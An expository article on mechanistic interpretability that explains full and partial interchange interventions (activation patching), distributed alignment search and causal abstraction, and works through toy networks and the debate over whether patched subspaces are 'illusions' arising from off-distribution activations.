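# Interpolating between activations: partial interchange interventions and blended concepts in neural networks

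## What an interchange intervention is, and what a partial one does

In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs a neural network on one input and overwrites part of its internal state with the corresponding state from a different input. If the output then moves towards the answer for the second input, the overwritten part carried some of the information that distinguishes the two inputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use this method widely and often call it activation patching. The usual experiment replaces the chosen state completely. A partial intervention moves it only a fraction of the way towards the second state, for instance from the state for "red" towards the state for "green". As the fraction increases, the output might change in proportion, or it might stay the same and then jump from one answer to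 the other.

A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. The list that a layer produces for a given input is called an activation. It is a vector, or a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Attention heads add information from other positions, and small subnetworks called MLPs add the result of processing each position by itself. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

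### A full swap, step by step

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the procedure by asking which parts of a language model are responsible for completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter picks a second prompt, "The Louvre is in", which differs only in the landmark. This is the source input, and the Colosseum prompt is the base input. The experimenter runs the model on the source and saves its activations, then runs it on the base and replaces the activation at one chosen place, such as the MLP output of one layer, with the saved one. Later layers compute from the altered state. The experimenter compares the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" with those from an ordinary run on the base, then repeats the procedure at other places in the model.

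The source prompt determines what the experiment can find. A swap from the Louvre prompt locates the parts that deal with the landmark. The Italian prompt "Il Colosseo è dentro" keeps the landmark the same but changes the language, so a swap from it locates the parts that store the language of the text.

Heimersheim and Nanda observe that even a full swap typically gives an output somewhere between the outputs for the two unpatched prompts. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show why in *Whose Effect Is It?* They measure the output as the logit of the source's answer minus the logit of the base's answer. If the two inputs have the same length, swapping every token position of one layer moves this measure exactly as far as replacing the whole input, because everything downstream depends only on those vectors. A swap at a single position need not move it by the same amount. In one of their examples, two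 movie reviews differ in two words, and swapping the state at either word alone, in an early layer, moves the answer about half as far as swapping the entire layer. The effect is partial because the state at the other word still comes from the base, not because the swapped vector is a blend. That vector comes entirely from the source.

### The algorithm that a swap tests

A swap that changes the output shows that the chosen location holds relevant information. To identify that information, we need a hypothesis precise enough to predict the result of each swap. The hypothesis is a high-level causal model, a simple algorithm with named variables.

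An introductory example on the Stanford AI Lab's blog uses a small network that adds three numbers correctly. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate sum, S1, keeps the third number separate, and then adds it to S1. On the base input [1, 3, 5], this algorithm has S1 = 4 and outputs 9. On the source input [4, 5, 6], it has S1 = 9 and outputs 15. Running the algorithm on the base input with S1 set to its source value gives 9 + 5 = 14.

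Now suppose the hypothesis is that a hidden unit of the network, L3, plays the role of S1. The experimenter runs the network on [1, 3, 5], replaces L3's value with its value from the run on [4, 5, 6], and looks at the output. An output of 14 is fairly specific evidence for the hypothesis, because 14 is the right answer to neither input. The output would have been 15 if L3 carried the complete total, and 9 if L3 had no role.

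One success could be luck, so researchers repeat the test over many pairs of inputs. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2022) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the share of swaps after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. The paper's smallest example shows why this is a stricter test than ordinary accuracy. A network computes the logical AND of two inputs, a and b, each of which is 1 for true or 0 for false. Its first hidden unit is 0.45a + 0.05b, and its second is 0.05a + 0.5b. The network answers "true" when the two units add up to more than 1, and it is right on all four possible inputs.

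With (false, true) as the base and (true, false) as the source, swapping the first unit gives the algorithm "true" from the source and "true" from the base, so it outputs "true". The network adds 0.45 and 0.5, gets 0.95, and outputs "false". Two units and sixteen ordered pairs of inputs give 32 such swaps. Their outputs differ on six of these, so the accuracy is 81.25%.

### Swapping a direction instead of a neuron

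Training doesn't force a network to give each variable its own neuron. A variable may instead correspond to a direction in activation space that involves many neurons, or to a subspace spanned by several directions. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, adapt the swap to this case by rotating the base and source activations into a new coordinate system, swapping some of the rotated coordinates, and rotating the result back before the network continues.

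They illustrate it with another AND network, whose two hidden units are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. The network answers "true" when the units sum to more than 1.8. The units are −0.34 and 0.94 on the base (false, true), and 0.60 and 1.28 on the source (true, true). Swapping the first unit gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network answers "false" where the algorithm answers "true". Undoing the rotation first recovers the two inputs, (0, 1) for the base and (1, 1) for the source. Swapping the first coordinate and reapplying the rotation then produces exactly the source's state, so the network correctly answers "true". The hidden state encodes the first input along a direction that combines both units.

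In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation beforehand. The full method, distributed alignment search, finds it by gradient descent, the same step-by-step adjustment that trains networks. Gradient descent changes only the rotation, leaving the network and the high-level model fixed, to bring the network's outputs after swaps closer to the high-level model's.

Geiger and colleagues tested a learned rotation on a network that takes two pairs of objects and reports whether the pairs match, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The rotation reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy for the algorithm that computes the two equalities separately and then compares them. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60%. They also learned rotations for untrained networks with random weights. Accuracy did not improve in small networks, but it rose above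 chance in networks whose hidden layer was far larger than the input. A flexible enough search can therefore find some agreement between an algorithm and a random network, so a high score is stronger evidence when the subspace is small.

The whole operation fits in one formula. Write h_base and h_source for the two activations, and P for a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace. The swapped activation is

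h_base + PPᵀ(h_source − h_base),

where PPᵀ keeps the part of the difference that lies in the subspace and discards the rest. For a single direction v the second term shrinks to a multiple of v. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) uses this form on Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, with one prompt about a person born in the 1920s and another about a person born in the 1980s. If v is the direction that the model uses for birth year, the swap should move its predicted decade away from the base's and towards the source's.

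### Replacing only a fraction

The formula for a swap already has the shape "base plus something", and a partial intervention scales the something down. Let the mixing fraction α run from 0 to 1. The interpolated intervention puts in place

h(α) = (1 − α) h_base + α h_source.

At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 this is the full swap. Multiplying out and collecting the terms with α gives

h(α) = h_base + α (h_source − h_base).

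So the experimenter adds a fixed vector, the difference between the two activations, with strength α. Researchers call adding a vector to an activation to change a model's behaviour steering, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes it as adding αv for some direction v. Interpolation differs from steering mainly by convention. People who steer usually reuse one vector on many inputs, at whatever strength works, while interpolation takes its vector from one pair of inputs and stops at the source activation.

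*Causality is Key* argues that a vector that reliably shifts behaviour is a control handle, but that calling it an internal variable of the model requires further evidence, such as evidence that it transfers to other kinds of input and combines properly with the rest of the computation. Similarly, if a partial swap changes the output smoothly as α goes from 0 to 1, that alone doesn't establish that the swap acts on an internal variable.

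To interpolate within a subspace, one multiplies the added term by α, which gives h_base + αPPᵀ(h_source − h_base). The 20-degree network is simple enough to work through by hand. With (false, true) as the base and (true, true) as the source, mixing the first rotated coordinate gives an output score (the sum of the two units minus 1.8) of about −1.20 + 1.28α. The score rises linearly with α, but the answer depends only on whether the score is positive, so it stays "false" until α reaches about 0.94 and then flips. An experiment that reports a model's top answer without its logits can therefore make a gradual change look abrupt.

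In a learned subspace, a full swap (α = 1) can overshoot the response that the source input itself produces. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that distributed alignment search often selects directions whose swap changes the output more than swapping the entire activation does. On CausalGym, a benchmark for such methods, it scores a median of two to three times as high as the whole-activation swap. They trace most of the excess to a training objective that keeps rewarding larger effects, and find that also swapping the rest of the activation would have reduced the effect.

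*Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (2026) applies partial interchange interventions to networks that decode spoken, mimed or imagined speech from electrodes in the brain. The experiment keeps the recording from one mode as the input, replaces the activation at one layer with a mixture of the activations from two modes, and measures decoding at α = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A full swap can show whether one mode's activation can replace another's. The intermediate values are meant to show whether the network treats the modes as separate categories or as points on a continuum.

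*Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) uses a learned map to translate one model's activation into another model's space, then mixes the two models' activations. It also lets α go above 1, which extrapolates past the source activation. At α = 2, the result is twice the source activation minus the base activation.

### Half of a sum

The Stanford example stops at the full swap, but it extends easily to a partial one. The base is still [1, 3, 5], with S1 = 4, and the source is still [4, 5, 6], with S1 = 9. At α = 0.5, the interpolated S1 is 6.5. The algorithm adds the base's third number, so the output should be 6.5 + 5 = 11.5, midway between the original output of 9 and the fully swapped output of 14. No two whole numbers add up to 6.5, so a network that has only received whole numbers has never computed this value.

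A network that adds linearly can still handle the mixed activation. Suppose the activation at L3 is always S1 times some fixed number u, plus a constant c. The base activation is then 4u + c and the source activation is 9u + c. Half of each gives 6.5u + c, the activation a sum of 6.5 would produce if an input could have that sum. If the later layers also read L3 linearly, the output is 11.5, and for other mixtures it is 9 + 5α.

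But a different network could pass all the same full swaps. It could have a separate unit for each possible sum and ignore any unit that is not fully on. This network would match the adding algorithm on every whole-number swap and score 100%. At α = 0.5, the units for 4 and 9 would each be half on, so the network would ignore both and have no sum to use. Interchange intervention accuracy counts only full swaps, so a perfect score does not determine how a network behaves at 6.5.

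### What a real value guarantees

In a December 2023 talk, *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, Atticus Geiger distinguished interchange interventions from steering on the grounds that an interchange intervention sets representations to "values that they actually take on for some real input". Steering and random perturbation don't guarantee this, and interpolation guarantees it only when α is 0 or 1. A mixture may still coincide with a real value. For example, if the source had been [4, 6, 6], with a first sum of 10, the halfway point would have been 7, an ordinary sum. Such coincidences are common with a single number but can't be counted on with a vector of several thousand entries, so the mixture may be an off-distribution activation, unlike anything that real inputs produce.

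Geiger's guarantee covers only the swapped part of the state. In the first AND network above, the failed swap left the two hidden units at 0.45 and 0.5. Each value occurs on some input, but no input produces both.

The theory still relies on this guarantee. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a formal treatment of these methods, assigns a meaning to an activation by finding an input that produces it and looking up the value of the high-level variable on that same input. If no input produces the activation, the assignment is undefined. The definition therefore links L3's activation on [4, 5, 6] to S1 = 9, but gives the halfway activation no value. The value 6.5 comes from an extra assumption that the network spaces its sums evenly along a line. If the output is not 11.5, an experimenter has to work out whether that assumption failed or L3 never stood for S1.

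## What "half red and half green" could mean inside a network

A sum of 6.5 has an obvious meaning even if no input produces it, but many concepts have no obvious midpoint. Suppose a language model reads "The apple on the table is red", and swapping in the activation from "The apple on the table is green" at one layer and position changes its answer about the apple's colour from "red" to "green". At α = 0.5, the model continues from the average of the two activations, but averaging them doesn't determine what the model should answer.

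### Five readings of the midpoint

The average could represent an apple that is red on one side and green on the other. A model that treats the average this way should describe the apple as "red and green". Questions about parts can detect this reading, because the model should answer yes to both "Is any of the apple red?" and "Is any of the apple green?", but no to "Is all of the apple red?"

*Beyond the Readout* (2026) describes a similar case with numbers. The experiments split the change inserted by a swap, found with distributed alignment search, into two components and take each from a different number. The output can then combine the tens digit of one number with the units digit of the other, so 47 and 82 would give 42. The units digit matched that of whichever number supplied one particular component, and random changes of a similar size did not reproduce the effect. But each component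 was inserted at full strength. An even mixture of red and green scales every component by one half, so nothing in it specifies which side of the apple is red. Interpolation is therefore unlikely to produce a two-coloured apple, even in a network that can represent one.

Alternatively, the midpoint could be a colour between red and green, depending on how the network arranges colours. Averaging the RGB values of red and green gives a dark yellow, taking the midpoint between them on the colour wheel gives a bright yellow, and mixing paint gives something brownish. In each case the model should give a third answer, whose probability is low at both ends of the line and peaks between them. The experimenter has to record the probabilities of answers other than "red" and "green" to detect this, because the difference between the logits for those two could pass through zero at the midpoint whether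 or not "yellow" had overtaken both.

The state might also represent uncertainty. A model that has read "The apple is either red or green" should give each of those colours a probability of about one half and give yellow very little. If the midpoint means the same thing as that sentence, the model should respond to both in the same way, including when asked whether a reader could tell the apple's colour from the text.

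Equal probabilities don't establish uncertainty, though, because both concepts could be present at half strength. If the model encodes red and green as directions in activation space, the midpoint contains half of each. Each color's effects later in the network, such as red raising the logit for "ripe", should then be half their usual size. The logits for "red" and "green" could easily be equal in this case too.

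Moving off the line between the two activations would help to distinguish these readings. An experimenter could start from a colourless state and add r times the red direction and g times the green direction. Interpolation keeps r + g = 1, which suits probabilities if the apple must be one colour or the other. Strengths don't have to sum to 1, so on that reading both concepts should have their full effects at r = g = 1 and weak effects at r = g = 0.2. The experimenter would need to measure the effects of red and green separately, because the difference between their logits could be zero in both cases.

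Finally, the mixture may mean nothing. The later layers will still compute an output, but they weren't trained on states like this one. Signs of this would be errors on unrelated questions about the same sentence (where is the apple?), or results that change erratically from one red–green pair to the next. A sensible answer doesn't rule it out. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes how an activation unlike the natural ones can activate pathways that ordinary inputs leave inactive. Those pathways may happen to produce the answer the experimenter expected. So if the model says "yellow" at the midpoint, a useful further check is whether its other answers also match those it gives about a yellow apple.

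Some of these readings are easier to tell apart when the output is a picture. *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation* (2024) takes two nouns, puts each in the prompt "a photo of a ...", and interpolates between the prompts' text embeddings (vectors that encode a prompt) at ratios from 0.1 to 0.9. The image generator Stable Diffusion then produces images from the results. A separate model, CLIP, scores how well each image matches each noun, and a cut-off learned from matching and mismatching pairs determines which concepts count as depicted. This distinguishes an image that shows both concepts from one that shows only the nearer one. Distinguishing a fused object from two objects side by side would take a further test, because both concepts are present in either case.

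### If red and green are the only values

Each reading requires different variables in the high-level causal model, except the one in which the midpoint means nothing. A two-coloured apple needs two variables, one for each side. An intermediate colour needs one variable with values between red and green. Half strengths of red and green need two numbers that can vary independently. Uncertainty needs either a probability or an extra value for "unknown". CEBaB, a benchmark built on restaurant reviews, already uses such a value, labelling food, service, noise and ambiance each as positive, negative or unknown.

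The simplest hypothesis about the apple uses none of these. It has one variable, C, with the values red and green. Causal abstraction requires a hypothesis to fix the range of every variable in advance, and this is the first definition in *Causal Abstraction*. The journal version, *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, writes π for the function from activations to values. At least one activation must map to each value of C, but some activations may have no value. Here π(h_red) = red and π(h_green) = green. Like the halfway sum, the average of h_red and h_green has no value if no input produces it.

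The causal model therefore makes no prediction at α = 0.5. It has one rule for answering when C is red and another for when C is green, and the researcher has no way to choose between them. The hypothesis is compatible with "red", "green" or "purple" as the output at the midpoint. If a comparison has to include an activation without a value, the theory assigns it the placeholder ⊥ only to record that the value is missing.

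One could repair this by giving every activation a value. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note that an earlier definition by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern required this. The worked example that Geiger and colleagues give does it only for the outputs. In the example, a small network compares pairs of shapes and has two output neurons, one for "true" and one for "false". The answer counts as true if the first neuron has the larger value and as false otherwise, so every possible pair of output values has a meaning. The intermediate neurons have a meaning only at the activations that the network's 81 inputs produce.

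Under the output rule, an apple state counts as red if it lies nearer to h_red and green if it lies nearer to h_green. The two-valued hypothesis then predicts a switch at α = 0.5. But the position of the threshold is a new assumption, because a threshold at 0.3 or 0.8 would agree with the results of all the same full swaps.

Whether two values are enough also depends on the behaviour that the model is supposed to explain. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, saying that the crimson caused the pecking is misleading, because the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. "Red" describes the cause better because it groups the shades that make no difference. By the same reasoning, if the layers after the intervention respond identically to every mixture from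 α = 0 to 0.45, a variable that has the value "red" for all of them describes the network well. If every change in α changes the output, the two-valued variable leaves out information that the network uses.

### If redness is a number

Now let the variable be a real number R, the degree of redness, which is 1 for h_red and 0 for h_green. If π assigns the mixture h(α) the value R = 1 − α, the hypothesis applies to every mixture h(α). At α = 0.3, for example, the redness is 0.7, and the algorithm must specify what to do with that value.

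A network that stores redness as a continuous variable R can still respond to interpolation in different ways. Its output changes linearly if it reports R itself, but switches abruptly if it reports "red" whenever R is above 0.5. So an observed switch wouldn't show that the network stores colour as one of two values, because it might store a degree and apply a threshold later.

The rule R = 1 − α also needs justification. For a concept such as height, the researcher can test such a rule on real inputs, for example by checking whether the activation for a text that mentions someone 1.75 metres tall lies between those for 1.70 and 1.80. But if every apple in the data is either red or green, no input has a redness of 0.7, and the rule holds only because the researcher has defined it that way.

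Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues permit such definitions, noting that one can define a translation into the high-level model directly for steering interventions. They add that an analysis that does this without also covering interchange interventions may show how to control the network but will not show how it reasons. On that view, a redness scale defined only on mixtures, without the two endpoints that real inputs supply, would only describe a way to control the network. Including the endpoints ties the scale to the network's ordinary computation at those two points, but everything between them still has to be tested.

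### Two functions that agree on every full swap

Full swaps can't do that testing, just as they couldn't tell the two adding networks apart. Measure the output as a share of the full swap's effect, so that 0 is the response to the base and 1 is the response after a full swap. Here are two networks' responses along the line:

f(α) = α

g(α) = ReLU(10(α − 0.45)) − ReLU(10(α − 0.55))

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is one of the most common operations in neural networks. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0.

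Both functions give 0 at α = 0. At α = 1, the two terms of g are 5.5 and 4.5, so g gives 1, as f does. But at α = 0.3, both terms of g are zero, so g gives 0 where f gives 0.3. At α = 0.7, the terms are 2.5 and 1.5, so g gives 1 where f gives 0.7. The function g stays at 0 until α = 0.45, rises to 1 by α = 0.55, and stays there. It takes only two ReLU units to build, so a trained network could easily contain something like it.

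Even a thousand more pairs of red and green sentences wouldn't distinguish f from g, because each full swap tests only the two ends of its own line. Testing the midpoint alone wouldn't help either, since f(0.5) and g(0.5) are both 0.5. The five values of α in the brain-to-speech experiments would distinguish the two functions, because at α = 0.25 and 0.75 one gives 0.25 and 0.75 and the other gives 0 and 1. But they would show only that the jump is somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. A full swap can help only if some third input has an activation partway along the line, because its response then supplies one of the missing points. For the apple, there may be no such input.

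### Linear in logits, curved in probabilities

Even with many values of α, the shape of the curve depends on what the experimenter measures. Suppose that only two answers are possible, and let d be the logit for "green" minus the logit for "red". The probability of "green" is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Suppose also that the network is linear in d, which rises from −6 at the base to +6 at the source, so d = −6 + 12α.

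| α | Logit difference d | Probability of "green" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.002 |
| 0.25 | −3 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | +3 | 0.95 |
| 1 | +6 | 0.998 |

Equal steps in α add equal amounts to the logit difference, but they change the probability unevenly. The probability changes by about 5 percentage points over the first quarter of the line and by 45 over the next. Most of the change, from 10% to 90%, takes place between α = 0.32 and α = 0.68. Someone who plotted only the probabilities might therefore wrongly conclude that the network has two stable states with a switch between them.

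The curve looks more abrupt when the network is more confident at the two ends. If d runs from −12 to +12, the probability rises from 10% to 90% over 18% of the line. If d runs from −1 to +1, the probability rises almost linearly from 0.27 to 0.73 and is 0.38 at α = 0.25. The same linear mechanism can therefore look like a switch on easy questions and a gradual blend on hard ones.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues treat interchange intervention accuracy, differences in probability and differences in logits as options for one similarity measure, and leave the choice to the application. The logit difference is more informative than the probability difference about whether the layers respond in proportion to α, because the conversion to probabilities comes after the last layer and is the same known formula in every model. The flat stretches of g would be visible in the logit difference, and the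 conversion couldn't have caused them. Probabilities are the relevant measure of what a user would observe. Anyone claiming that a network responds linearly therefore needs to specify which quantity they measured.

### A network with real colours in between

In a network that processes actual colours, the values between red and green are ordinary inputs. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, trained small autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce their input after compressing it, on colours. In the main version, an encoder with 16 hidden units turns a colour's red, green and blue values into four numbers. The network divides these by their overall length, which places every colour on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in four dimensions. A decoder, also with 16 hidden units, turns this position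 back into a colour. The training colours came from the entire range of red, green and blue values, so they included yellow, orange and olive as well as red and green.

Fraser and Wielopolski also chose in advance where red should go. They labelled about 83 of the 96,064 training examples as red, and training pulled those towards an anchor at the point (1, 0, 0, 0). Another 108 or so labels pulled vivid colours towards the first two dimensions, where they formed a colour wheel. The positions of the other colours emerged during training. Colour is also continuous inside much larger networks. In *The Latent Color Subspace*, Pach, Bader and colleagues found a structure of hue, saturation and lightness in the compressed image space of FLUX.1, a text-to-image model, and used it to predict and control the colours of generated images.

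For such a network, a real-valued variable needs no special definition. To find out what lies between red and green, a researcher can feed in yellow, record the activation and compare it with the mixture of the red and green activations. An ordinary full swap with yellow as the source tests the in-between value directly.

The published experiments remove red instead of mixing it with green, but they show that redness comes in degrees. The intervention subtracts each activation's component along the red direction. This raised the average squared error of the reconstruction from 0 to 0.284 for red but didn't change it for lime or purple, which are perpendicular to red on the wheel. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a plainer account of the same work, describes orange as somewhat degraded and cyan as unaffected. Across colours, the error closely followed the square of the similarity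 to red (R² = 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect fit), as one would expect if the decoder's output shifts roughly in proportion to the amount of red removed. The researchers chose this model for its high score on this kind of measure, but the average R² over all 60 training runs was still 0.95.

Even here, a linear mixture of two activations isn't the activation of the colour between them. Red and green are 120 degrees apart on the colour wheel. If the network spaces its hues evenly, as the positions of lime and purple suggest, the average of the red and green activations points exactly towards yellow but has a length of only 0.5. It therefore lies inside the sphere, while the encoder always places colours on the surface.

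The decoder's output for a point inside the sphere is uncertain. Removing the red component from pure red leaves almost nothing, so the activation ends up near the centre. Fraser and Wielopolski expected the decoder to output middle grey there, with an error of 0.25, and red did come out dark grey. The centre is also the midpoint between red and its opposite, cyan, and the average of their red, green and blue values is middle grey. An experimenter who mixed red with cyan and saw grey could take it for a correct intermediate colour, when it may only be the decoder's default output. *Experiment 2.2*, a notebook from an earlier stage of the project, warns that behaviour inside the sphere should be poorly defined. For example, when red was removed, a reddish orange came out green, and greener than yellow did, although yellow is closer to green on the wheel.

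If the activations are mixed before the network rescales them to length 1, the rescaling moves the mixture from the interior back to the surface. The midpoint of red and green is then yellow, provided the two activations had equal lengths before mixing. Equal steps in α still don't produce equal steps in hue. With red at 0 degrees and green at 120, the hue is 19 degrees at α = 0.25, 60 at α = 0.5 and 101 at α = 0.75, whereas even spacing would give 30, 60 and 90. The hue changes slowly near both ends and faster in the middle, even though the network has no separate categories for red and green.

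## Why a mixed activation may match no real input

The mixture of red and green fell inside the colour network's sphere because the surface of a sphere, unlike a solid ball, isn't convex. A set of points is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Ordinary training doesn't require the activations of real inputs to form a convex set. They may lie on a curved surface, or form separate clusters with nothing in between, as they might if every apple in the data is either red or green. Interpolating between two real activations may then pass through no others.

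### The length of the midpoint

How far the midpoint falls below the surface depends on the angle between the two activations. Let a and b have length 1, and let θ be the angle between them, so that their dot product is cos θ. The squared length of the midpoint is

|(a + b)/2|² = (1 + 1 + 2 cos θ)/4 = (1 + cos θ)/2 = cos²(θ/2),

so its length is cos(θ/2). That is 0.98 at 20°, 0.87 at 60° and 0.71 at 90°. At 120°, the angle between red and green in the colour network, it is 0.5. For other values of α, the squared length is 1 − 2α(1 − α)(1 − cos θ), so the mixture is shortest at α = 0.5. If the two activations are perpendicular, the length is already down to 0.79 at α = 0.25.

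Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) interpolate between language model activations in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* to see how the output changes. They expect most mixtures to have roughly the usual length. They argue that normalisation layers keep residual stream vectors near a hypersphere (a sphere in many dimensions), and that in so many dimensions most straight lines between two such vectors also stay near it.

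Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the midpoint of two equally long activations with random directions is about 29% shorter than either. The smallest model that Janiak and colleagues use, Qwen2-0.5B, has 896 numbers in its residual stream, and in 896 dimensions the angle between two random directions is usually between 86° and 94°. The idea that high dimensionality keeps the midpoint close to full length may come from a different fact, which is that almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. In 896 dimensions, 99.99% of it lies in the outermost 1% of the radius. But that describes a point picked at random from the ball, not the midpoint of two points on its surface.

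Real activations aren't random directions either, so the claim could still hold for many pairs. Suppose every activation is the sum of a shared vector and an individual part, all perpendicular to one another. If the shared vector is as long as the individual part, two activations are 60° apart and their midpoint has 0.87 of the usual length. If the shared vector is three times as long, they are only 26° apart and the midpoint has 0.97 of the usual length. The angle has to be below about 36° to keep the midpoint within 5% of the usual length. This angle is easy to measure for each pair and worth reporting next to any result at α = 0.5.

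### What normalisation repairs

The model also normalises the mixed activation. The Qwen2 models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. The OLMo models, which Janiak and colleagues also study, use layer normalisation, which first subtracts the average entry. In both cases, the next attention head or MLP receives a vector of standard length, even if the midpoint in the residual stream was too short.

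Normalisation corrects the length only in the copy that the attention head or MLP reads. In these models, each layer adds its output to the original, unnormalised vector. If that vector has 0.71 of its usual length, an addition of normal size is about 1.4 times as large relative to it as usual, so it changes the vector's direction more than it would on a real input.

Dividing a vector by its length doesn't change its direction. The midpoint of two perpendicular activations of equal length points 45° away from each. If one is for a red apple and the other for a green apple, and the activations for each colour all lie within 10° of one another, the midpoint is far in angle from both groups, before and after normalisation.

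### Full swaps can leave the distribution too

A full swap within a subspace can also produce a combination of coordinates that no input produces, like the 0.45 and 0.5 in the first AND network.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, by Satchel Grant and colleagues, proves that mixed activations that match no real input are hard to avoid. Suppose the real activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r), both on the disc's edge, gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. A set contains the result of every such swap only if it includes every combination of the values its coordinates take separately. Among convex sets, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition.

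This condition is independent of convexity. A disc is convex, so mixtures of its points stay inside it, but swapping coordinates between two of its points can give a point outside it. Swapping coordinates between two corners of a square always gives a corner, but the midpoint of two corners is never a corner, so the set of four corners is not convex. A partial swap within a subspace is certain to give a real activation only if the set of real activations meets both conditions.

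### A patch that works through an unused unit

Leaving the distribution matters most when the experiment still gives the expected answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) describes how this can happen when patching along a single direction. That direction may be the sum of two others. The first correlates with the information of interest, but later layers ignore it. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but hardly varies on real inputs. Patching along either one alone does little, but patching along their sum uses the variation in the first to activate the second.

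Suppose a toy network receives a number x, computes three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero, so the third alone determines the output. An interchange intervention with x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source swaps the component along the direction halfway between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The activations differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along the chosen direction is (2, 2, 0), so the hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had transferred the input, but the third unit, which determines the output in every ordinary run, is still at 1.

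Interpolating along this direction gives the state (1 + 2α, 2α, 1) and the output 1 + 4α. At α = 0.5 the output is 3, midway between 1 and 5. No real input produces the corresponding state, (2, 1, 1), because the second unit is never active on a real input. Mixing the entire activations also gives 3 at the midpoint, but there the state is (3, 0, 3), which the input 3 produces. The two methods have identical output curves, so the curves can't show whether a mixed state matches a real input.

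Makelov and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, using prompts like "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model relies on a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second. Makelov's team swapped activations between prompts that differed only in the order of the two names, so a successful swap should make the model prefer the wrong name. They measured the model's preference for the right name as the difference between the two names' logits, then calculated what percentage of it the swap removed. A value above 100% means the preference reversed.

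Distributed alignment search found one direction in the hidden units of the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after that layer. An MLP multiplies its hidden activation by an output matrix, which maps some directions to zero. Changes along these directions, which form the matrix's null space, can't affect anything later in the network. For the residual stream, the query matrices of the attention heads that copy the name served as an approximate guide to which directions matter.

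| What the swap replaces | MLP hidden units | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Null-space part alone | 0% | 13.9% |
| Entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect when the part that does nothing by itself is removed, and swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the right answer. This matches the toy network. The residual stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect after the same kind of removal, and Makelov and colleagues conclude that it reflects a signal the model really uses.

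"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" reports a stronger version of this problem in GPT-2 XL, using 40 pairs of facts such as the locations of two landmarks. Patching along a learned direction in an MLP's hidden layer could change which fact the model recalled. The effect vanished when the direction's null-space part, which doesn't affect the MLP's output, was removed, and patching the whole MLP had almost no effect. The paper predicts that this is common wherever an MLP sits between two layers that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP receives the signal those layers use, so its hidden units usually correlate with that signal. It also has more hidden units than the residual stream has dimensions, so some pattern of hidden activity can usually write the same signal, even if that pattern never occurs on the task.

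### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" (Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers). They regard these effects as discoveries about how networks represent information, and they argue that a correct explanation can fail the null-space test. In the toy network, the third unit is obviously the right one to patch. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 with only the remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test the correct direction would also count as an illusion.

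The result depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length, although the formula for a subspace swap requires a vector of length 1. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to increase the loss, but in this example it removes the loss, and the output is 5 again. The suspicious direction also passes the rescaled test, because a network with a single output responds to only one direction in its last hidden layer. The toy network is therefore weak evidence about whether the test is reliable. The comparison isn't trivial in GPT-2 Small, where the MLP writes to 768 dimensions.

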